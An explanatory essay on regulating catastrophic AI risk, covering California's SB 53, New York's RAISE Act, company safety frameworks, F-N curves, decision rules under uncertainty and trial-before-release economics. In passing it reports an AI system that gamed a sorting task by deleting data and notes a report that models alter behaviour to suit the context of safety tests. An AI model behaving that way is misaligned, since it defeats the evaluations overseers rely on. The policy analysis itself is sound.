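The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law applies to models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this duty covers five to eight companies.

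The list of causes excludes some harms that pass the damage threshold. If the faulty dosing update killed 10,000 people, the deaths would be 200 times the threshold but would not count, because the update involves no weapon, crime or loss of control. The single-incident requirement also excludes harm that builds up through many small failures, even if the total is enormous.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill's standard was narrower than SB 53's because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test is a poor fit for rare disasters because they are improbable by definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring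 it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect January 1, 2027.

### One threshold for very different disasters

SB 53's threshold determines which risks a company has to plan for, but not how much more careful it must be about the largest ones. An attack that causes $1 billion in damage and one that causes $1 trillion both count as catastrophic. The EU's threshold for a serious incident is even lower, at a single death.

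How much this matters depends on how heavy the tail is. Suppose losses above $1 billion follow a power law with α = 0.7 and a cap of $10 trillion. About 1 in 126 of them would exceed $1 trillion, and these would account for about two thirds of the expected loss. A company could then plan well for typical catastrophes and still fail to address most of the expected loss. With α = 1.5, only about 1 in 32,000 would exceed $1 trillion, and they would account for less than 3 percent of the expected loss.

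A low threshold covers the largest disasters without requiring lawmakers to guess the tail index. But it gives companies no legal reason to spend more on preventing a $1 trillion loss than a $1 billion one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum fine under SB 53 for breaking a published plan is $1 million per violation.

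Training compute is an even weaker proxy for severity. A recital to the AI Act states that thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Compute predicts general ability fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of how many people depend on a model or how good its safeguards are. California's threshold is ten times the EU's, which suggests that neither corresponds to a known level of danger.

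A compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Kolt and colleagues point out that models can also gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. The EU's threshold is more flexible, because the Commission can add models below it and must update the number when technology changes.

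### Company thresholds

AI companies set their own limits in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Under most of these, a company must strengthen its safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. One of OpenAI's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it can produce a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

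Capability thresholds work well for unprecedented disasters because developers can test for an ability before it causes harm. They also don't rely on a disputed probability. But they don't show how much risk a company accepts once its safeguards are in place.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. No company fully stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

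Some companies did quantify severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term. Even with OpenAI's definition, an outsider can't tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster each year or only a 1 in 1 million chance.

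The assessment is based on companies' written policies rather than their actual practices. It covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, since the other industries developed their practices over decades.

Some frameworks limit only the risk that a model adds to what is already possible. Meta commits to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed equally dangerous abilities without similar protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

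This can make sense for a single company, since holding back a model achieves little if a similar one is freely available, but it works badly for an industry. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 0.1 percentage points from where the previous release left it. Each company can call its own contribution small, but together they add half a percentage point, or $5 billion a year in expected loss.

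### Limits for each size of disaster

Regulators of dams and chemical plants combine probability and severity. For every number N, they limit how often accidents that kill at least N people may happen, and the limit gets stricter as N rises. Engineers call the resulting line an F-N curve, for frequency and number of deaths. It works like an exceedance probability, with deaths in place of money.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A Dutch guideline for chemical sites long allowed accidents that kill at least 10 people no more than once in 100,000 years, and those that kill at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. Dam authorities in the United States and Australia use charts that set similar limits.

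A simple limit has the form

F(N) ≤ C / N^k

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. C sets the overall strictness, and k sets how quickly the limit tightens for larger events.

An AI system that causes ten separate deaths a year has the same expected loss as one that kills 10,000 people in a single disaster every 1,000 years, because both average ten deaths a year. The table shows the limits when C is 10, which only just allows the ten separate deaths.

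| Deaths in one event | Highest frequency allowed with k = 1 | Highest frequency allowed with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10 a year | 10 a year |
| 10 or more | 1 a year | 1 in 10 years |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |

Both systems are exactly at the limit when k = 1, but when k = 2 the system that causes the rare disaster exceeds it by a factor of 10,000. The curve therefore separates the two only if k is above 1, as in the Dutch guideline.

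The formula for the limit is also a power law, with k as its tail index. A regulator who chose k = 1 would allow a harm with an infinite average death toll unless something capped the toll. With k = 2, the average is finite.

Whether to be stricter about large events is partly an ethical choice. A death in a disaster is no worse for the victim than a death in a small accident, yet a regulator using k = 2 might spend far more to prevent it. The case for being stricter is that a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and cause further deaths, and that estimates for the largest events are the least reliable, which is a reason to leave a margin.

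F-N curves can also rule out a system that causes fewer deaths on average than one they allow. With k = 2, a system that killed 100 people once every 900 years and did no other harm would fail, even though it would cause about 0.11 deaths a year, compared with about 16 for a system that passes by sitting exactly at the limit for every death toll. A regulator can reduce this problem by also limiting average deaths per year.

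### The data that AI limits would need

Nobody could check such limits for AI by waiting for accidents. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million years without a disaster to show that one happens less than once in 10 million years. Chemical engineers instead estimate how often an accident will happen by dividing it into steps with known rates. If a valve fails once in 100 years, its backup fails 1 time in 100, and the wind blows toward a town 1 time in 10, a toxic cloud should reach the town about once in 100,000 years.

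A similar calculation for AI-assisted attacks would need the number of serious attempts each year, the share that get past the model's safeguards and the share of those that succeed. With invented figures of 100 attempts a year, 1 in 100 getting past the safeguards and 1 in 1,000 of those succeeding, one attack would succeed every 1,000 years on average. Developers can test safeguards, and intelligence agencies may know something about attempts, but the chance that an attack succeeds once it gets past the safeguards is largely guesswork. A full curve would also need a range of death tolls for each kind of attack and, for accidents, the number of organizations that depend on each model.

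Company commitments omit even the most measurable of these figures. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework set a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of misuse attempts that may get past them.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that the steps are independent. If whatever breaks the valve also breaks its backup, the toxic cloud reaches the town once in 1,000 years, not once in 100,000. Similarly, an attacker skilled enough to defeat an AI model's safeguards is probably more likely than the average attacker to succeed at the rest of the attack.

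A regulator would then have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole industry. If 50 models each met a limit of one disaster in 10,000 years, the industry could still cause a disaster every 200 years on average. An industry-wide limit would prevent this, but the regulator would have to divide it among competing companies.

As a modest first step, companies could publish rough frequency ranges for disasters of a few sizes, such as 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths. The EU's Code already asks them to estimate probability and severity. The ranges would be as uncertain as other expert estimates, but outsiders could see which companies tolerate more risk and when a company relaxes its standards.

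### Do regulators focus on the wrong harms?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI regulation mainly targets immediate harms, such as biased lending, and neglects "algorithmic black swans", rare, very damaging events that are hard to predict. Kolt found that the US and EU proposals of the time had gaps in how they covered general-purpose systems, the spread of AI tools to malicious users, and damage to social and political institutions. Market forces are unlikely to fill these gaps, because AI companies don't pay for most of the harm they cause to society.

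Kolt proposes that regulators try to anticipate large-scale harms, keep testing new approaches, and combine different measures that are unlikely to fail together and can expand quickly. Kolt also wants cost-benefit analysis to give more weight to the worst outcomes.

The law has changed since Kolt wrote. The final AI Act covers general-purpose models, and SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes. Kolt's criticism still applies to how SB 53 treats harm to institutions, because the law's definition of catastrophe counts only deaths, injuries and property damage. AI-generated propaganda that destroyed public trust in elections, for example, would not qualify.

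Critics of broad catastrophe rules reply that the rules are vague and costly and distract from harms that are already happening. The charge of vagueness has some support. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework under SB 53. Cohere leaves autonomous AI out of its framework partly because it considers studies of that risk too immature.

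The cost of these rules depends on what they require. SB 53 mainly requires a few large companies to publish a plan, which they can easily afford. A rule that delayed a major model could cost far more.

The worry that catastrophic risks distract from present harms is harder to test. Kolt and colleagues cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* with the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on everyday uses such as hiring but kept those on systemic risk, the opposite of the pattern Kolt described. But the EU attributed the delay to late standards and compliance costs, so it is weak evidence of such distraction. Some measures also help with both everyday and catastrophic harms. For instance, counting the organizations that depend on each model would help regulators respond to ordinary outages and estimate the largest losses.

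## Which decision rules work when probabilities cannot be trusted?

No decision rule is best in every case where probabilities are unreliable. Some rules need exact probabilities, some need only a range and some need none, and applying them to the same facts can lead to anything from no regulation to a ban. Which rule to choose depends mostly on how much a regulator would give up by guarding against the worst outcome.

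### One decision, several rules

Suppose a government must choose among no new rule for frontier AI, a licensing system and a ban on more capable models. The table gives the hypothetical net benefits, in trillions of dollars, of each option in three possible futures.

| | Benign future | Bad future | Catastrophic future | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 4 | −100 | −100 | 95 |
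| Licensing | 16 | 5 | −20 | −20 | 15 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | 20 |

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that the chooser should first discard any option that never does better than some other option and does worse in at least one future. This step removes nothing here, because each option is best in one of the futures. The chooser still needs a rule for picking among them, and decision theory does not single out one as correct.

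Cost-benefit analysis rests on the expected value rule, which is to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average payoff. Suppose the government is confident that the benign future has a 90 percent chance but doesn't know how to divide the other 10 percent among the other futures. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected values are 18.4 − 104p for having no rule, 14.9 − 25p for licensing and −5p for the ban. Having no rule has the highest expected value when p is below about 4.4 percent, and licensing does when p is above that. Even if the benign future is less likely than 90 percent, the ban can have the highest expected value only when the chance of catastrophe is above 25 percent.

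Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is the ban, which loses $5 trillion at most.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought maximin too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret instead. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best option for that future. In the catastrophic future, having no rule loses $100 trillion and the ban, the best option there, loses $5 trillion, so the regret of having no rule is $95 trillion. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret across the futures is smallest, which in this example is licensing.

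Worst-case expected value suits a government that trusts a range of probabilities but no single number. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) lists it as "maximin expected utility". The government finds each option's lowest expected value across the range, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If p lies between 1 and 8 percent, the lowest values are $10.1 trillion for no rule and $12.9 trillion for licensing, so licensing wins. If p lies between 0.1 and 4 percent, they are $14.2 trillion for no rule and $13.9 trillion for licensing, so having no rule wins. Only the top of the range affects the result, so one alarming estimate can decide the policy if the government includes it.

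### Judgments that remain

All these decision rules require someone to list the possible futures. If the government leaves out the catastrophic one, the maximin choice changes from the ban to licensing, and the minimax-regret choice changes from licensing to no rule. Dominitz and Manski warn against "incredible certitude", a firm belief without a credible foundation, such as the belief that catastrophe is impossible. They also warn against the opposite mistake of disregarding credible evidence by listing too many possibilities.

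Decision rules that don't use probabilities still need payoffs, and with a heavy tail the worst payoff is the hardest to estimate. If a catastrophe under licensing cost $26 trillion instead of $20 trillion, the largest regret for licensing would rise to $21 trillion and the ban would become the minimax-regret choice.

Adding an option that the government then rejects can also change which policy minimax regret selects. Suppose a crash program of AI defenses would lose $30 trillion in the benign future and $10 trillion in the bad one but gain $2 trillion in the catastrophic one. Its largest regret is $50 trillion, so the rule would not select it. But including it raises the largest regret for licensing to $22 trillion, so the rule selects the ban, whose largest regret is $20 trillion. An interest group could exploit this by adding a carefully chosen proposal to the list.

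If all three futures are treated as equally likely, licensing has the highest expected value, at about $0.3 trillion. Sunstein objects that equal probabilities are as arbitrary as any others when there is no evidence for them. They also depend on how the analyst divides up the futures. Splitting the benign future into five varieties would lower the probability of catastrophe from one third to one seventh without any new evidence.

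### The case for precaution

The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but its versions differ greatly in strictness. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, compares three of the more than twenty definitions:

- The weak version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. When damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.
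- The strong version comes from a 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers and activists at Wingspread in Wisconsin. It doesn't mention costs, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.
- The strictest version forbids a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is compatible with cost-benefit analysis. The strictest version would in practice ban frontier AI, since tests cannot prove that a system poses no risk. Some opponents of AI regulation defend the reverse, an "innovation principle" that permits new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. Neither side can prove much about an unprecedented disaster, so under the strictest precautionary principle or the innovation principle, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

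In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the Lawfare article mentioned earlier, Tokson (2024) argues for applying maximin to AI. In Tokson's view, when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, regulators should choose the policy with the best worst case rather than wait for better estimates. Governments already act on climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities.

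Tokson also denies that the risk is a pure guess. For AI to cause extinction, researchers would have to build AI that surpasses people and fail to align it with human interests, and humanity would then have to lose out to it. There are partial precedents for each step, such as AI systems that beat people at Go, a system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it, and the many species that humans have wiped out. These precedents make the steps more believable but don't establish a probability for any of them.

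Tokson's argument depends partly on a probability, since he cites a survey in which most AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equivalent. Anyone who accepts that figure hardly needs maximin, because at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, licensing already has a higher expected value than no rule ($12.4 trillion versus $8 trillion). Tokson's recommendation is also milder than maximin's. He supports SB 1047, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for frontier developers, while maximin leads to the ban in the table.

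The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only cases where the chooser can't rely on probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and finds the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner built a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and the other brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should take the second option, because the extra $50 matters little.

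AI meets Rawls's condition about gains much less easily. In the table, the ban forfeits $20 trillion in the benign future, and a real ban might also prevent treatments for serious diseases.

### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein accepts that maximin can be reasonable but sees serious problems with it in three situations:

1. **Removing the worst case may cost too much.** Suppose the ban cost $19 trillion in every future. Maximin would still prefer it to licensing, which could lose $20 trillion. A government that followed the rule for ten or twenty possible catastrophes might have nothing left for dangers that are known to be likely.
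2. **It may give up very large benefits.** If no rule brought $2,000 trillion in the benign future instead of $20 trillion, maximin would still pick the ban, because it never looks at the best outcomes.
3. **It may create new uncertain risks.** Suppose there is a fourth possible future, with a pandemic that only advanced AI could stop, in which no rule gains $10 trillion, licensing gains $5 trillion and the ban loses $150 trillion. Maximin then picks licensing.

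Encryption is a real example of the second problem. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it. After courts and officials rolled back the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. However, the worst case for encryption was far milder than an AI catastrophe, so the comparison is more useful for judging the drawbacks of precaution than its benefits.

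Earlier writers have also misjudged where maximin applies. Sunstein notes that Gardiner used it to support precaution about genetically modified crops, and that the philosopher Jon Elster did the same for nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

Sunstein argues that maximin does not assume infinite risk aversion when regulators truly have no probabilities, contrary to a common objection from economists. Infinite risk aversion means refusing a tiny known risk whatever the reward, and these regulators don't know that the risk is tiny. The objection holds if they know, for instance, that the risk is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent.

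Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is and what regulators would lose by avoiding it. Moving from no rule to licensing costs at most $4 trillion and saves $80 trillion in a catastrophe. Moving from licensing to a ban costs $16 trillion in the benign future and saves $15 trillion in the catastrophic one. Even without probabilities, the case for precaution is strong for licensing and weak for the ban.

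Phillips-Robins adds that most real policies make a disaster less likely but can't rule it out. If a $100 trillion catastrophe remains possible under all three options, their worst outcomes are the same, so maximin ranks them equally. Minimax regret works better here, because a loss that no option could prevent causes no regret.

### Can regulators do without probabilities?

Phillips-Robins calls deep uncertainty an incoherent concept in practical policymaking. People may claim that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow, but they still take the train. If they thought the chance was more than negligible, they would stay home.

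A betting argument called a Dutch book supports this view. Suppose someone will pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if an AI catastrophe happens, and $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $110 together and pay $100 whatever happens, so the buyer loses $10. To avoid guaranteed losses like this, people have to set betting prices that follow the laws of probability. Someone could also avoid the loss by refusing to bet, but Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers don't have that option, because doing nothing is also a choice with consequences.

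The argument shows that probabilities should be consistent with each other, but not which ones are right. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe and a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe are as consistent as 60 and 40. A choice also reveals little about the chooser's beliefs. A government that picks licensing might think p is above 4.4 percent, or it might be following minimax regret and have no view about p.

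Sunstein makes a similar reply, using two Labrador retrievers as an example. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' decisions about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still face real uncertainty. Likewise, a person's decision to draw from an urn with an unknown mix of blue and green balls is not evidence about the mix.

In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as the original fears. They note that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

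Phillips-Robins is right that regulators can't avoid assumptions about how likely a disaster is, since even deciding which futures are realistic requires some. But a single number can hide how weak those assumptions are. Giving a range is more honest, and it is enough to choose between licensing and no rule if every credible estimate of p is on the same side of 4.4 percent.

### When a tiny probability dictates policy

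The opposite error is fanaticism, where a tiny chance of a vast harm determines the decision. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The victim does not believe the threat, but if the number is large enough, even a minute chance that it is real seems to give paying the higher expected value.

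This reasoning is hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by about 0.1 percent of its current value. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than 1 chance in 10^21 of giving any extra life.

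Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three unattractive implications. Reckless theories recommend giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. Timid theories sometimes recommend passing up a gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories imply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

One way to avoid recklessness is to treat probabilities below a cut-off as zero, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. According to an online *Summary* of work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, the French scholars Buffon and Condorcet suggested cut-offs of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 144,768 respectively, while Monton considers the right level partly subjective.

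The choice of cut-off matters for AI. According to the same summary, Kosonen thinks spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly cut extinction risk by at least 1 in 100,000, which would save an average of at least 80,000 lives among today's 8 billion people. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is small enough to ignore under Buffon's cut-off but not under Condorcet's. If the cut-off applies to the risk of extinction itself rather than to the reduction, the spending might pass both.

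Buffon's cut-off also conflicts with ordinary regulation. The value of a statistical life reflects what people pay to avoid risks as small as 1 in 100,000, which anyone who followed Buffon would ignore. "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian" points out that societies routinely prevent or insure against risks of one in a million.

Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that the result of applying a cut-off can depend on how someone describes the danger. An AI-assisted attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 is above Buffon's cut-off. If an analyst divides it into attacks on ten equally likely cities, each has a chance of 1 in 50,000, and the rule ignores them all. Applying a cut-off to one AI model at a time also hides risks that add up across the industry, as do the limits for individual models discussed earlier.

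Pruss (2022) proposes a gentler method, which replaces the most extreme and improbable values with less extreme ones, so that a rare disaster still counts but not at its full size. For a fat tail, this works like the caps on losses discussed earlier and has the same weakness, that the average depends on the cutoff the analyst chooses. For losses of at least $1 million with a tail index of 0.7, counting the worst 1 in 10,000 as equal to the smallest of them gives an average loss of about $170 million. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 gives about $540 million.

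Intuition is a poor guide to the right level. Beckers and colleagues quote the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people either neglect very unlikely events or give them too much weight.

A cut-off can be a reasonable defense against a claim like the mugger's, which has no evidence behind it and gets its force only from the size of the threat. It is much less useful for AI catastrophe. Even the general forecasters' median estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament, 0.38 percent, is 38 times Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000. Someone who distrusts that estimate can't use the cut-off either, because applying it requires knowing whether the risk is above or below it.

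### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision making, the RAND method that Farber discusses, is a way to find a policy that performs acceptably under many different assumptions, even if it is not the best under any of them. Lempert and Popper began developing it in the early 1990s, while working on climate change and the move from communism to markets in eastern Europe.

Analysts first need a standard for acceptable performance. For the example, let a policy be acceptable if its expected value is within $5 trillion of the best option's. The three policies meet this standard under different conditions:

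- No rule fails once the chance of catastrophe passes a level between about 5 and 11 percent, depending on how likely the other futures are.
- The ban is acceptable only if the benign future is less than about twice as likely as the catastrophic one.
- Licensing is acceptable whenever the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent or less.

The analysts would then try to fix the remaining weakness in licensing. If an emergency power to shut down dangerous models would cost $0.5 trillion in the benign and bad futures but halve the loss in a catastrophe to $10 trillion, licensing with this power would be acceptable whatever the probabilities. The search for failures is the method's main advantage over minimax regret, which only ranks the policies already on the list.

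Ziosi and colleagues note that the method is common in climate and disaster planning but that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. There is no generally accepted model of how a loss of control over AI would happen.

Experts disagree about which policies reduce the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that licensing would leave fewer companies in the market and make more products depend on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all. They also favor making powerful AI widely available for defense, but admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. An analysis that included both risks might find no strong policy that performs acceptably in every future.

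Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prioritize "no regret" measures, which should help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are easy to defend but may not be enough. If they cost $0.1 trillion in the benign future and cut the loss in a catastrophe from $100 trillion to $90 trillion, they would be well worth having. But in that catastrophe, the country would still be $85 trillion worse off than under a ban.

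### When each rule is defensible

Expected value is the right rule when the probabilities come from good records or well-tested models, as with everyday errors in the hospital dosing tool. It is also defensible with poor estimates if every credible estimate leads to the same choice. It is hardest to defend when an expensive policy depends on one disputed probability.

Worst-case expected value suits a regulator who can justify a range of probabilities but not a single probability within it. The regulator should explain how it chose the top of the range, because that number may determine the policy. If the top comes from a single outlier, the rule is nearly as extreme as maximin.

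Minimax regret is more useful when nobody can defend even a range of probabilities and both too much and too little regulation could cause large losses, which fairly describes the dispute over frontier AI. Before relying on the answer, a government should check that it stays the same under reasonable changes to the payoffs and the list of options.

Maximin is defensible when a precaution costs little, gives up no great benefit, and prevents an outcome much worse than any it could cause. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders might qualify, since it could make biological weapons harder to build with or without AI. A ban on frontier AI would qualify only if its supporters could show that the lost benefits were small or that the chance of catastrophe was very high.

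Robust decision making works well when there are several credible models of the harm and policymakers have time to improve their options. It can be especially helpful when people who disagree about the probabilities could still agree on a policy. All the calculations above treat the decision as final, but a government can often start with a mild rule and tighten it later.

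## Should regulators act now, test first or wait for evidence?

Regulators should usually require a trial before a risky AI release that nobody can undo, as long as the trial is quick and likely to reveal the harm. A trial lets them gather evidence while they can still stop the release. If they wait for evidence without gathering any, companies may release the system first.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It exists when a mistake is hard to undo and people expect to learn more before they have to decide. For example, a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. A one-off comparison between releasing now and never releasing leaves out this value because it treats the decision as final.

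### What a trial is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model brings a net benefit of $10 billion if it is safe and a net loss of $100 billion if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 5 percent. Immediate release then has an expected value of 0.95 × $10 billion − 0.05 × $100 billion, or $4.5 billion, so a one-off comparison favors it.

A trial that costs $1 billion and always detects harm raises the value to $8.5 billion, because the company releases the model only if it is safe. A less reliable trial is worth less:

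| Share of harmful models that the trial detects | Value of testing first | Gain over immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $8.5 billion | $4 billion |
| 50 percent | $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 20 percent | $4.5 billion | none |
| 10 percent | $4 billion | −$0.5 billion |

Testing can also keep regulators from banning a useful product. If the chance of harm were 15 percent, immediate release would have an expected loss of $6.5 billion, so a one-off comparison would lead to a ban. With a perfect trial, the same model would have an expected value of $7.5 billion.

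Critics of catastrophe probabilities distrust numbers like the 5 percent, but choosing between testing and immediate release doesn't require a precise figure. Testing is better whenever the chance of harm multiplied by the detection rate is above 1 percent. A trial that catches half of all harmful models is therefore worth running if the chance of harm is above 2 percent.

A small trial is less likely to reveal a rare harm than a common one. Suppose a harmful model causes a disaster only when it reaches the one user in a million who would use it for an attack. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. Reaching the 20 percent detection rate in the table would take about 223,000 users, and the trial itself might cause the disaster.

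Experts can do better by testing a model for dangerous abilities than by waiting for a user to find them. But according to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can alter their behavior to suit the context. This makes safety tests harder to trust.

### Why a cap can work better than a tax

A developer may not want to run the trial that society needs. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this problem in two periods:

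1. The developer offers its system to n users. The chance that this reveals how harmful the system is equals (n/K)^a, where K is the number of users that guarantees an answer and a is below 1. If a is one half, a trial with a quarter of K has a 50 percent chance of being informative.
2. Everyone sees the result, and the developer then sells the system to the whole population or withdraws it.

The developer is more optimistic than society about the harm to other people, and the regulator can't tell how much more.

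Making the developer pay for the harm is the textbook remedy, but it can fail when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. If they agreed, having to pay for all the actual damage would lead the developer to make the right choices. But suppose that, in the earlier example, the regulator puts the chance of harm at 15 percent and the developer puts it at 1 percent. The developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages and to gain $9.9 billion, so it releases a model that the regulator expects to cost society a net $6.5 billion.

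The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the expected harm. This makes a premature full release less attractive, but an optimistic developer still tests the system on too many people, because it expects the trial to go well and lead to large sales. A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on each developer's beliefs. If the regulator asked about them, developers would exaggerate their worries to lower their tax.

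Guerreiro and colleagues show that a limit on the number of users solves this problem. The regulator either allows full release or caps the trial at the size beyond which adding users would do more harm than the extra information is worth. After the trial, the regulator approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. Every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants as many users as the cap allows, and the regulator doesn't need to know what developers believe.

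The result depends on the regulator having accurate beliefs and on small trials being informative. A regulator who was too fearful would set the cap too low. Because a is below 1, the first few users reveal the most, and in the model some trial is always worth running when full release looks too risky. But when harms are very rare, each extra user adds roughly the same tiny chance of discovering them, so a small trial may not be worth running.

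Reversibility matters even more. In the main version of the model, the developer can withdraw a full release after the first period, so society can release first and learn from that whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected harm. Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a release that nobody can reverse. A trial then has no value in the model, because no decision remains to be made. Many real cases lie between the two. For example, a company can let selected customers use an AI model on its own servers and later decide whether to publish the weights. Testing first helps most in cases like this, where the trial is reversible and the full release is not, as in the worked example.

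Britain's financial regulator introduced limited trials for new financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators now use them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos as an example of an AI company holding back a product to learn about its risks to society, which many people found implausible when the paper was first presented. But Anthropic chose the terms itself, whereas in the paper's model the regulator sets the cap and makes the final decision.

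### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study the adoption of a new technology across an economy. Each sector can keep an old technology that improves by 2 percent a year or switch to a new one that improves faster. In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it then could not switch back, and would suffer continuing damage of one to five times their output. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that none is coming.

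Their formulas give the following best rates of adoption:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors using the technology if it improves by 2.6 percent a year | Sectors using it if it improves by 3.8 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4 percent | 3 percent | 5 percent |
| 30 | 5.3 percent | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 3.3 percent | 78 percent | 30 percent |
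| 50 | 2.0 percent | 100 percent | 58 percent |
| 60 | 1.2 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

After the first couple of decades, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because its greater abilities also make a disaster worse and delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But if the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The right speed of adoption therefore depends heavily on the size of the worst harms, which a heavy tail makes hardest to estimate.

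The timetable of 40 to 60 years is only as reliable as its inputs. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) instead assumes that society learns from adopting it. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the paper finds that this can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

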